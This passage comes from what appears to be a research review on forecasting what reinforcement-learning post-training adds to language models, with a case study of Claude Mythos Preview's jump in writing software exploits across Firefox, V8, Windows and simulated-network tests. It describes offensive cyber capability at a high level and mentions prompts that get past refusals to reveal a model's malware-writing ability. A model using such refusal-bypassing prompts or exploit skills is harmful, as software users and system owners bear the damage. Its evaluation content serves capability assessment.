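The first factor of the learning signal is small when correct answers are rare, and the second is small when the steps are almost perfect, because little is left to correct.

| Margin per step (Δ) | Signal from 5-step problems | Signal from 45-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.00000000000001 |
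| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.0064 |

A model with a margin of 0.5 learns almost nothing from 45-step problems. If the training set also contains 5-step problems, training on them can raise the margin until the model can learn from the longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, because the model moves from easy problems to hard ones without anyone putting them in order.

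The process slows when the gap between problem lengths is large. Longer problems contain more wrong instructions, so the margin on them lags. The model then has to become nearly perfect on the short problems before the long ones provide any signal, and by then the short ones provide very little. The reward on long problems stays on a plateau near zero while the model slowly gets better at finding the right instruction, and then the reward climbs quickly. Huang and colleagues proved that the length of this plateau grows as a power of the number of possible states, whereas the rise from 1% to 99% success takes time roughly proportional to the length of the problem. Problems of intermediate length make the plateau much shorter.

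Multiplication experiments tested this on real language models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but when it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mixture contained every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths one after another and made some progress even on the longest. When the mixture contained only three-, six- and nine-digit numbers, the model hit a long plateau, and its accuracy on the longest problems stayed at zero throughout.

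An evaluator can use this by testing shorter versions of a task, since the model should start solving those first. The multiplication results also show that a failed training run is weak evidence of a limit, because training on a better mixture of problems might succeed. But the theory covers only tasks that get harder by getting longer and whose steps are all already known. Many hard problems need an unfamiliar step or a search for the right plan, and Huang and colleagues say their analysis does not extend to these.

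### Problems that stay unsolved despite correct attempts

Chen and colleagues found that a model often fails to learn a problem even after solving it a few times, although calculations based on rare successes suggest that it should learn. They trained three small models on mathematics and followed the problems that each had initially solved in under 10% of attempts. They called a problem unlearnable if the model produced correct solutions during training but still solved it in under 10% of attempts at the end. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and counted a problem as learnable or unlearnable only if the result was the same in all three runs.

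| Model | Learnable | Unlearnable | No correct attempt in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.6% | 30.2% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 31.6% | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.2% | 16.7% | 47.2% |

A shortage of correct attempts could not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues kept the ratio at one correct attempt to seven wrong ones for every problem, reusing old successes where necessary, and the gap remained. Loosening the limits on how far training can move the model did not close it, and neither did fine-tuning on correct solutions from another model.

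Before training, the model assigned similar probabilities to its correct solutions on learnable and unlearnable problems, so these probabilities would not have predicted which problems it would learn. The direction in which those solutions would change the weights was a better indicator. On learnable problems, the changes tended to agree with those from the rest of the training set, so progress on other problems helped. The agreement was much weaker on unlearnable problems.

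Many of the correct answers also came from bad reasoning. In one example, the model, asked for the volume of a region, described a square with impossible corners, made several more mistakes, and still gave an answer the checker accepted. Rewarding such an attempt reinforces the mistakes along with the answer. A success rate slightly above zero can therefore be misleading, so evaluators should read the successful attempts before treating them as early signs of a skill. The experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 3 billion parameters, so the problem may be smaller in larger models.

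### A small share of decisions accounts for most of the gain

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which choices account for the improvement after training. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the single-attempt success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The team generated each solution with the base model but substituted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions changed only about 4% of tokens but raised the success rate to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training.

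Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% of the gain. Trained models also often write "Wait" before checking their work, but forcing the base model to write it at set points lowered its success rate to 4.5%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the points where the two models disagreed, after the "Alright" opening, gave a success rate of 14.7%. The trained model's advantage therefore came largely from which tokens it chose at particular points.

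Power sampling did not reproduce the gain on these harder problems, although Karan and Du had found that it could nearly match GRPO on MATH500. The sampler scored 9.6% and 13.8% on the 2024 and 2025 papers, while the trained model scored about 23% on each. The sampler was limited to 8,192 tokens per response and often ended without an answer, so a higher limit might have helped.

Success rates on individual decisions multiply, as they did in the 20-step task. If the base model gets each of 20 decisions right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. At 768 attempts per training step, finding one success would take about 1,400 training steps on average. If training on easier problems raised the rate to 95% per decision, the model would succeed 36% of the time. The base model could already make every decision in the solution, but no practical test would have found the whole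 solution.

Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training created new lines of reasoning. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model and the trained model each solved about 61% of the problems, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Together, the two models solved 67.5%, reliably more than the trained model alone but not clearly more than the base model alone. This suggests that a trained model's own pass@k can understate the value of what it has learned, because training also makes its attempts less varied.

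### Where the two views conflict

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the bounds of what the trained model can do. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues note, so this claim can be tested only with a limit on the number of attempts. DELTA provides a clear counterexample to the limited claim, with a model that failed 12,800 times before reinforcement learning and solved nearly every puzzle after it. The model had already had some post-training, so this is evidence about what reinforcement learning can add to a given starting model, not specifically to a raw base model.

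Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in tasks and training methods. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics models on benchmarks where the base models could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts, so there was little new to gain. Those models had trained on general sets of maths problems and were rewarded only for the right answer. Sun and colleagues chose a task that their model always failed, trained it on hundreds of puzzles of the same kind, and used partial credit to get started. With a pass-or-fail reward alone, their model made no progress either.

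The two sides still disagree about how often ordinary training on a broad mixture of tasks adds new abilities. Wu and colleagues' results suggest this is uncommon, since even ProRL learned to solve only about 6% of the questions its starting model had never solved. Sun and colleagues reply that broad mixtures hide such gains, because a hard problem may need hundreds or thousands of training steps and comes up too rarely to get them. If they are right, small gains from broad training are weak evidence of what a developer could achieve by concentrating on one dangerous task, especially one where a program can award partial credit.

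## Predicting post-training gains from the base model

A reinforcement learning run can take days on expensive hardware, so developers would like to know what it will add before starting. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 problems before training and 30 after. Beforehand, an evaluator might try to predict how much the score will rise, which problems the model will learn to solve, or when during training the rise will come. Recent studies predict the rise in score fairly well in some settings, the particular problems less well, and the timing hardly at all. The rise in score is often the least useful of these for safety, because a forecast of 20 more points on a hacking benchmark doesn't show whether the model will manage the one attack the evaluator is worried about.

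### When a higher score leads to a worse model

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and tend to pick the fine-tuned version with the best score. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a good way to choose. They took Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, two models that had already had some post-training, and fine-tuned them on different amounts and kinds of maths solutions. They then trained the fine-tuned versions with GRPO and compared their average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

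The best score after fine-tuning often did not lead to the best score after reinforcement learning. Mistral scored higher after eight passes through the same fine-tuning examples than after two, but the eight-pass version scored lower once both had gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions had a similar effect. These solutions resembled what the model already wrote, so its score rose quickly, but it then gained much less from reinforcement learning.

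Two base models with the same pass@1 can differ in how much they gain from post-training. For example, hypothetical model A solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the others, while model B solves each problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 64 attempts per problem, A still scores 50% and B scores almost 100%. GRPO can improve B but not A, because it needs a mix of successes and failures on a problem.

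Kang and colleagues therefore tried pass@64 as a predictor, estimating it from 256 attempts per problem. Their other predictor was held-out loss, the prediction error on solutions kept out of the fine-tuning data. This loss rose when a model had trained on the same examples too many times.

The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the final score.

| What differed between versions | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
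|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | | 0.98 |

The loss column is empty in the last two rows because the held-out solutions resemble some training sets more than others, which makes the comparison unfair.

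These correlations are high, and a developer can rank candidates this way without any reinforcement learning. Predicting the final score is harder. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to half of the versions and used it to predict the other half. When the number of examples and passes varied, pass@64 explained 87% of the variation in Llama's final scores but only 57% in Mistral's. Held-out loss did better for Mistral, at 79%. Fitting the line also requires a developer to complete some reinforcement learning runs first.

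A third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not fit the pattern. Fine-tuning raised its score substantially, but its score after reinforcement learning stayed about the same or fell. Kang and colleagues left it out of the correlations because there was little difference between its versions to predict. The good results therefore come from two models and one subject.

### Training from unfinished base models

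In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and ran reinforcement learning (GRPO) from checkpoints saved along the way. As early as the 4-billion-token checkpoint, 8% of the way through pre-training, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%.

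Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it, on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a developer could check whether reinforcement learning will work by measuring the base model's pass@k, which takes little compute.

This relation helps predict a model's final score, but it is less useful for predicting how much training will raise that score. If training added exactly 15 points to every checkpoint, the scores before and after would be perfectly correlated, but the gain would not depend on the starting score. In the same study, a 4-billion-parameter model started with a higher score on MATH than the smaller one but gained no more from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training increased its gains considerably. The pre-training data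 may therefore be a better predictor of the gain than the model's size.

### The upper edge of what models achieve

Someone planning a new model needs a broader forecast of how well a model with a given amount of pre-training compute could perform after good post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this with an upper-envelope curve. On a chart of benchmark scores against pre-training compute, with one dot for each post-trained model, this curve runs along the top edge of the dots rather than through the middle like an ordinary trend line.

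Zhang and colleagues place the curve so that about 98% of models fall on or below it. The single best score would be a poor guide, because it tends to rise as more people submit models and one odd result can determine it. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on the hardest level of the MATH problems, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8%.

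The curve has an S shape:

$$q(C) = y_0 + H \cdot \sigma(a + b \log_{10} C), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

C is the compute used to pre-train the base model, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and y₀ + H is the highest. The constants a and b set where the curve rises and how steeply. When fitting the curve, Zhang and colleagues weight the error for a model above it about 49 times as heavily as for one the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up to the top edge of the data. At 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the curve reaches 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

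They tested how well the curve holds over time by fitting it to models from one period and checking it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the share can never be more than 2 points too high, and a share 2 points too low means that 4% of models beat the curve instead of the intended 2%. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute.

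Better evidence comes from a separate set of about 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. Curves fitted to models from before mid-March 2025 still lay above nearly all of the new scores, and the main exceptions were in mathematics. In a related estimate for models with 13 billion parameters, the upper edge of scores on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the earliest date in the data to 94% at the latest. Some of that rise probably came from longer pre-training, because this estimate holds the number of parameters fixed but not the compute.

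Post-training added most in mathematics and instruction following. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the upper edge of performance, so their scores were a reasonable guide to what post-training could achieve. In mathematics, they scored far below the upper edge, which also kept moving.

A new training method could raise the whole curve without any change in pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues expect that too many models would then score above the old curve, and that researchers should fit a new one. In a period with 200 new models, about four should score above the curve, and 30 would be a clear sign that something had changed. But those 30 models would already exist, so the curve can show that a new method has raised the limit but can't predict that one will.

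### Which problems a run will fix

Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, asks which particular problems a model will get better at. The study covers eight post-training runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and ten that started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Most of the trained models are public checkpoints from different research groups. (Duan calls both starting models base models, although the first had already learned from another model's written reasoning.)

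Duan sampled each starting model up to 256 times per competition maths problem and each trained model 64 times. The main analysis covers problems that the starting model solved at least once but in no more than about 10% of attempts. The gain on a problem is its success rate after training minus its success rate before.

A weak prediction could mean that the signal is poor or that the gains are mostly random. To tell these apart, Duan first measured how far the runs agree with each other. The method splits the runs into two halves, averages the gains on each problem within each half, and calculates the correlation r between the two sets of averages. A standard formula then gives the reliability R of the average over all the runs:

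$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r}, \qquad \text{highest expected correlation} = \sqrt{R}$$

For example, if r is 0.68, R is 0.81, and even an excellent signal's correlation with the average gains should not exceed 0.9. A signal with a correlation of 0.45 would explain 0.45²/0.81, or 25%, of the predictable variation.

Duan found a limit of about 0.9 for both starting models, so largely the same problems improve across separate runs from the same model. Which problems improve depends on the starting model, as average gains from the two models had a correlation of only 0.25 on the problems they shared. A description of each problem, including its topic and number of solution steps, captured just 2% of the predictable variation.

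Measurements of the starting model predicted gains better, but still not well. Its success rate correlated with the average gain at 0.19 for the DeepSeek model and 0.29 for the Qwen model. A larger model's success rate on the same problems correlated more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.45. The best signal or combination of signals captured 30% of the predictable variation in gains for one starting model and 24% for the other. When Duan used the same signals to predict final accuracy instead, they captured 54% and 58%, which is a good reason for caution about charts that compare scores before and after training.

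An existing post-trained checkpoint was a better predictor. Duan held out each run in turn and predicted its gains from those of a single run from a different source on the same starting model.

| Predictor of a new run's gains | DeepSeek starting model | Qwen starting model |
|---|---|---|
| One existing post-trained checkpoint | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| A larger model's success rate | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Best signal from the starting model | 0.28 | 0.16 |

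Duan computed these correlations using separate samples of the starting model for the two runs. Each gain subtracts an estimate of the starting model's success rate. If the runs shared samples, an unluckily low estimate on one problem would make both trained models appear to have improved on it, and the runs would look more alike than they are. With shared samples, the checkpoint's correlations were 0.52 and 0.34.

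Even the checkpoint does not explain most of the variation in a new run's gains, because only about a third of that variation was common to the other runs. Most of the rest was specific to the individual run.

This predictor also requires a checkpoint already post-trained from the same starting model. A checkpoint built on last year's model is a poor substitute, since gains carried over weakly between the two starting models. A new base model has no suitable checkpoint until its first post-training run is finished, and evaluators can then test the result directly, so the predictor is useful only for later runs. It may also fail for a new training method. Nearly all of Duan's runs used reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning, so their agreement doesn't show that a different method would fix the same problems.

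The approach is still useful for open-weight models, which many groups post-train. An evaluator could study one early checkpoint to get some idea of what later groups will achieve with similar methods.

### When the rise will come

Results from early checkpoints show why timing is hard to predict. Bansal and colleagues describe two reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint, at 4 billion tokens, and differed only in their random seed. Training reward was nearly identical, but one model improved substantially on GSM8K while the other barely improved with a single attempt and got worse at pass@32. The second model's reward on separate validation problems reached only 10%, which it earned just for using the right format.

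Both runs started from the same weights, so no measurement of the checkpoint could have distinguished them. The validation reward separated them only partway through training. By 10 billion tokens of pre-training, results depended less heavily on the seed. For the earlier checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked, so reinforcement learning from that checkpoint could produce the rise from 2% to 18%, but not every run would.

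Seeing the start of a run helps somewhat in predicting the rest. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the remainder. The forecasters included curve-fitting programs and language models that were also given each run's settings and code. A skill score of 0 means a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 means it was perfect. The best score was 0.66 on the loss curves of pre-training and fine-tuning runs, but 0.43 on reinforcement learning runs, where the best curve-fitting program scored only 0.13.

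Few of these runs may have contained a sudden jump, so the scores are little direct evidence of how well forecasters can predict when a jump will happen. The same study's data on AI research agents offer a closer comparison. They track the best result an agent has found so far, and these curves stay flat for long stretches and then step up. On single runs, no forecaster did better than repeating the last value, and the language models often predicted improvements that didn't happen.

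### Predictors that need some success to begin with

The studies by Kang, Bansal, Duan and Zhang all rely on successes that have already happened. Pass@64 is zero for any model that never solves the task, so it gives the same forecast whether or not the model would learn the task. Duan excluded problems that the starting model never solved. Bansal and colleagues' checkpoint at 4 billion tokens could already solve about 2% of GSM8K. An upper-envelope curve consists of scores that post-trained models have already reached.

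No one has tested these predictors on a case like DELTA, where a model failed all 12,800 attempts before reinforcement learning taught it to solve nearly the whole family of puzzles. Held-out loss and the likelihood of a correct solution can still vary when a model never succeeds, but none of the four studies tests whether they predict gains on such tasks. Snell and colleagues' emergence law comes closest because it starts from models that perform at chance, but it also requires some of them to succeed after fine-tuning.

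## Exploit development in Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at attacking software that the company gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic had tested earlier Claude models on some of the same tasks, including a test that gave partial credit. We can therefore check what those scores showed about a dangerous capability before it appeared.

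Attacking software takes two skills. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw in a program. Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a way to control the program, for example by making it run the attacker's code. Earlier models were already good at discovery, and Claude Mythos Preview's jump came mainly in exploit development.

### A ladder with almost empty upper tiers

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic test covering about 1,000 open-source projects. In each run, the model starts from one of roughly 7,000 entry points into the projects' code and tries to cause the most serious crash it can. Anthropic grades the result on five tiers, which it defines in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8.

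| Tier | Score | What the model achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | The program crashes because it misuses memory |
| 2 | 0.4 | The program writes data outside the memory it should use |
| 3 | 0.6 | The attacker chooses an address in memory that the program uses |
| 4 | 0.8 | The attacker writes chosen data to a chosen place |
| 5 | 1.0 | The attacker controls which instructions the program runs |

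Each model had one run per entry point. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two earlier Claude models, each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a few at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, all ten on fully patched software.

Results at the lower tiers did little to predict results at the higher ones. Only about one in 260 of Opus 4.6's crashes went beyond tier 2. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many lower-tier crashes, so at the same ratio it would have gone beyond tier 2 two or three times. It did so more than ten times, mostly at tier 5. An average score would have hidden this, because the 595 lower-tier crashes add at least 119 points to the total and the ten at tier 5 add only 10.

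The earlier models' zeros at tier 5 are also weaker evidence than they seem. A model with no successes in 7,000 runs could still have a true success rate as high as 0.04%, and Mythos Preview's rate was 0.14%. The ladder results are therefore compatible with Opus 4.6 already being able to succeed very rarely, and Mythos Preview succeeding roughly three times as often.

Anthropic later ran the test on about 830 harder entry points. The first two rows below come from the Opus 4.8 system card, and the others come from the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, published in September 2026.

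| Model | Targets with any score above zero | Targets at tier 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 38.5% | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |

The last four models found flaws at almost the same rate, yet Mythos 5.1 reached tier 5 four times as often as Opus 5. The share of targets with any crash mainly measures discovery, so an evaluator could not have used it to identify which of these models was best at developing exploits.

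### Two exploits against 181

The most widely quoted evidence of the jump comes from Firefox. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. They then asked it to write exploits for these flaws, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

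These figures come from somewhat different tests. ThreatCluster's *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, a repost of Anthropic's technical account, puts the original number of attempts at around 350, with varied hints about where to look. According to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic standardised the test for that model by grouping the crashes into 50 categories and running five attempts from each, or 250 in all, with half credit for partial control. The success rates were therefore about 0.6% in the original test and 72% for Mythos Preview. Both tests used Firefox 147 and flaws that Opus 4.6 had found. Both also left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage from a successful attack, so the exploits would have needed a further step to work on a complete browser.

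Anthropic also ran Opus 4.6 on the standardised test, which allows a fairer comparison. *Firefox 147*, an outside summary of the system card's charts, says that Opus 4.6 got at least partial control in 15.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 84%, so the difference in conditions does not explain the gap. The 84% matches Carlini and colleagues' counts, since 181 plus 29 is 84% of 250.

Opus 4.6's 15.2% corresponds to about 38 attempts. If it wrote full exploits as rarely as before, nearly all of those were partial successes, which a pass-or-fail count would have missed. The partial successes were an early sign, but the published March results included only complete exploits.

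The size of the jump also depended heavily on which flaws were in the test. Almost every successful Mythos Preview run used the same two flaws. Anthropic repeated the test without them, and *Firefox 147* summarises the results.

| Model, without the two easiest flaws | At least partial control | Full exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 7.6% | About 0% |
| Mythos Preview | 85.2% | 4.4% |

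Removing two flaws cut Mythos Preview's rate of full exploits from 72% to about 4% but hardly changed its rate of partial control. On this version of the test, partial control therefore jumped between models while full exploits rose only slightly. Mythos Preview still used four different flaws to run its own code across the two versions, while Opus 4.6 used one.

In a post on 6 March, Ben Asher and colleagues warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long. They based this on the general rate of progress rather than on a score. Anthropic may already have known something about the new model by then, since Carlini and colleagues describe a month of findings from Mythos Preview up to 7 April.

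### Finer grades, published in May

A benchmark with more steps between a crash and full control might have given better warning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on a new benchmark of this kind, ExploitBench. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built it from 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It divides exploit development into 16 capabilities and checks each one automatically.

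Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) and later models made progress on the middle steps, where the attacker gains some control inside V8's own sandbox. Mythos Preview was the only model that could reliably escape that sandbox. It gained full control with 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model did so even once in the same scaffold.

The finer grades therefore show progress about two months before Mythos Preview, when the number of full exploits was still zero. Evaluators could not have used this warning, because the benchmark did not yet exist. It would also have been little help in predicting when full exploits would appear, since other models reached the middle steps too and still produced none.

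Results on Windows show that a model can have most parts of an exploit and still fail. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 21 recent Windows security updates. The models had to identify the flaw each update fixed, trigger it on an unpatched machine, and use it to take full control.

| Model | Flaws triggered (of 21) | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|
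| Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 13 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 18 | 8 |

The number of flaws triggered rose gradually, while full exploits went from none to eight. In several attempts, Opus 4.8 built the main components of an exploit but could not combine them. Partial credit for components would have put its score close to success, but would not have shown how hard the last step was.

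Small gains in reliability may explain part of the difference. In a similar test on 18 Firefox updates, Xiao and colleagues ran three models 50 times on each flaw. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each did so for only one. If an exploit needs several such steps in a row, these gains compound, as in the 20-step task.

A larger test also shows that Opus 4.6 could already exploit some flaws. ExploitGym, which Cheng and colleagues also used, contains 898 known flaws across a wide range of software. With two hours per flaw and the main security defences switched off, Opus 4.6 exploited 15 of them as intended (1.7%) and Mythos Preview exploited 157 (17.5%). The success rate rose tenfold, but an evaluator running this test in February would have seen a low rate rather than zero.

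### Halfway through a 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a partial-credit score that gave a clearer sign of coming success. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of its ten attempts.

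An evaluator who saw Opus 4.6 get halfway had good reason to take the next model seriously, but the averages don't show how the improvement came about. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, or about 220 steps in total, and its three complete attempts account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems either to have got stuck at roughly the same point as Opus 4.6 or to have completed the attack. This would be consistent with the attack having a few difficult steps in the middle, and with a model that gets past them being able to complete the rest.

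The network was an easier target than many real ones because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that point, so a higher limit might have produced more complete attacks.

### Whether the model was ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) merges about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index that gives a broader view than any single test. On this index, Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. An evaluator who extrapolated that trend would have expected a model this capable around November 2026, and so would have prepared for it too late.

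Even this assessment overstates how well the trend could have anticipated the model in April, because much of the measured lead comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which researchers published after Anthropic announced it. Some of the older tests had little room left to measure improvement. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges it was given from Cybench, a set of security competition problems, on every attempt, so the score could not show how much further its ability went.

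AISI tracks time horizons on cyber tasks at an 80% success rate, instead of METR's usual 50%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over six months, the first rate implies growth of about 70% and the second about 140%. The revision already indicated that progress had sped up, but Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could not measure precisely by how much, because its suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It also does not know whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

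Sceptics argue that Mythos Preview was a fairly ordinary step. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The models appear tied partly because several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum. A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second network, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. In Epoch AI's index, which uses the later version, GPT-5.5 is only about 3 months ahead of trend.

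The sceptics have better evidence outside exploit development. On general software tasks, adding Mythos Preview to METR's data changes AISI's estimate of the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. In vulnerability discovery, the startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. In curl, a heavily audited program, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Reported vulnerabilities rose sharply at 21 large organisations after the model's release, but so did spending on finding them, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. Epoch AI therefore considers the advance clear in exploit development but uncertain in discovery.

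One measure of exploitation also looks close to trend. Cheng and colleagues added up the simulated money that models could steal from flawed financial contracts, and found that the total had doubled about every 0.7 months across Claude models since Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview's total of $35 million was about 75% more than the next best model's. But this version of the test had only 12 contracts, so a single valuable one can change the total a lot.

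### What produced the gain

Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and the ability to work without supervision. This is plausible, since someone who can trace and repair a subtle flaw knows much of what an attacker needs. But the word "explicitly" leaves room for indirect training. For example, reinforcement learning on ordinary programming tasks could strengthen the same skills without anyone intending to teach attacks.

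Later models make the explanation look incomplete. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability. Opus 5 scores 160.7 on this index and Mythos 5 scores 159.5, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet on the standardised Firefox test, Opus 5 wrote 131 working exploits and Mythos 5 wrote 221. Anthropic describes Opus 5, too, as a general-purpose model without specific training for cyber tasks. Anthropic has not explained why two models with nearly equal general scores differ so much at writing exploits.

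Mythos Preview also broke the trend in that general index. Anthropic's capability trend became 1.86 to 4.3 times steeper, depending on where the company divided the period, though the model's own score was very uncertain. In the model's system card, Anthropic attributes the change to specific advances by human researchers and withholds the details as sensitive. By September, the company had concluded that the jump was a one-time upward shift, after which progress continued at about its earlier pace.

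Outsiders can rule out some explanations for particular results. ExploitBench ran all the Claude models in the same scaffold, so a better scaffold does not explain the gap between them, though better elicitation might have improved Opus 4.6's results. The only other model on the ExploitBench leaderboard to gain full control did so with 2 of the 41 flaws, in a private scaffold. The later version of Mythos Preview performed better than the early one, which suggests that training late in development added something, but AISI does not say what changed between them.

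None of this evidence separates the effects of model size, training data and reinforcement learning. That would require versions of the model that differ in only one of these, which Anthropic has not released. Access to the base model would help show whether later training created the ability or made an existing one more reliable. If the base model wrote a working exploit once in several thousand attempts, the ability probably already existed, and testers could have detected it before later training began by sampling enough attempts.

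## Latent and absent capabilities, and which can be detected in principle

Evaluators need to define what it means for a model to have a capability before they can call one latent or absent. One success in several thousand attempts suggests that a model has the capability, but one in a trillion does not, because a program that types random characters also succeeds eventually.

### When a model counts as able to do a task

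A pianist can play a sonata even when there is no piano in the room. Philosophers often explain such claims by saying that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying. Some philosophers have adapted this account to machine learning models. In their version, a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. These conditions include the prompt, the sampling method and any software around the model.

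Roughly, an output counts as an attempt if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only the wording does. The word "attempt" does not imply that the model has intentions. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 81 to every question, then asks for 46 + 35. The model answers 81, which is correct, but it would also answer 81 if the sum were 47 + 35, so its output is not an attempt at addition. This condition rules out prompts that give away the answer and helps identify models that have memorised a test.

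What a model can do can differ from what it usually does. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware, its success rate on those requests may fall to zero. This isn't evidence that the model has lost the ability, because it is refusing the requests rather than attempting them. A prompt that gets past the refusals may show that the model can still write malware.

The account's weakness is that it sets no limit on the conditions. A prompt could contain a textbook chapter that teaches the method, or a tool could do the whole task. Someone has to decide how much help to allow, and that decision can change whether a capability counts as latent or absent. The account also treats a fine-tuned model as a new model, so success after fine-tuning is only indirect evidence about the original, though it is fairly good evidence if very little fine-tuning was needed.

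### Stating the elicitation budget

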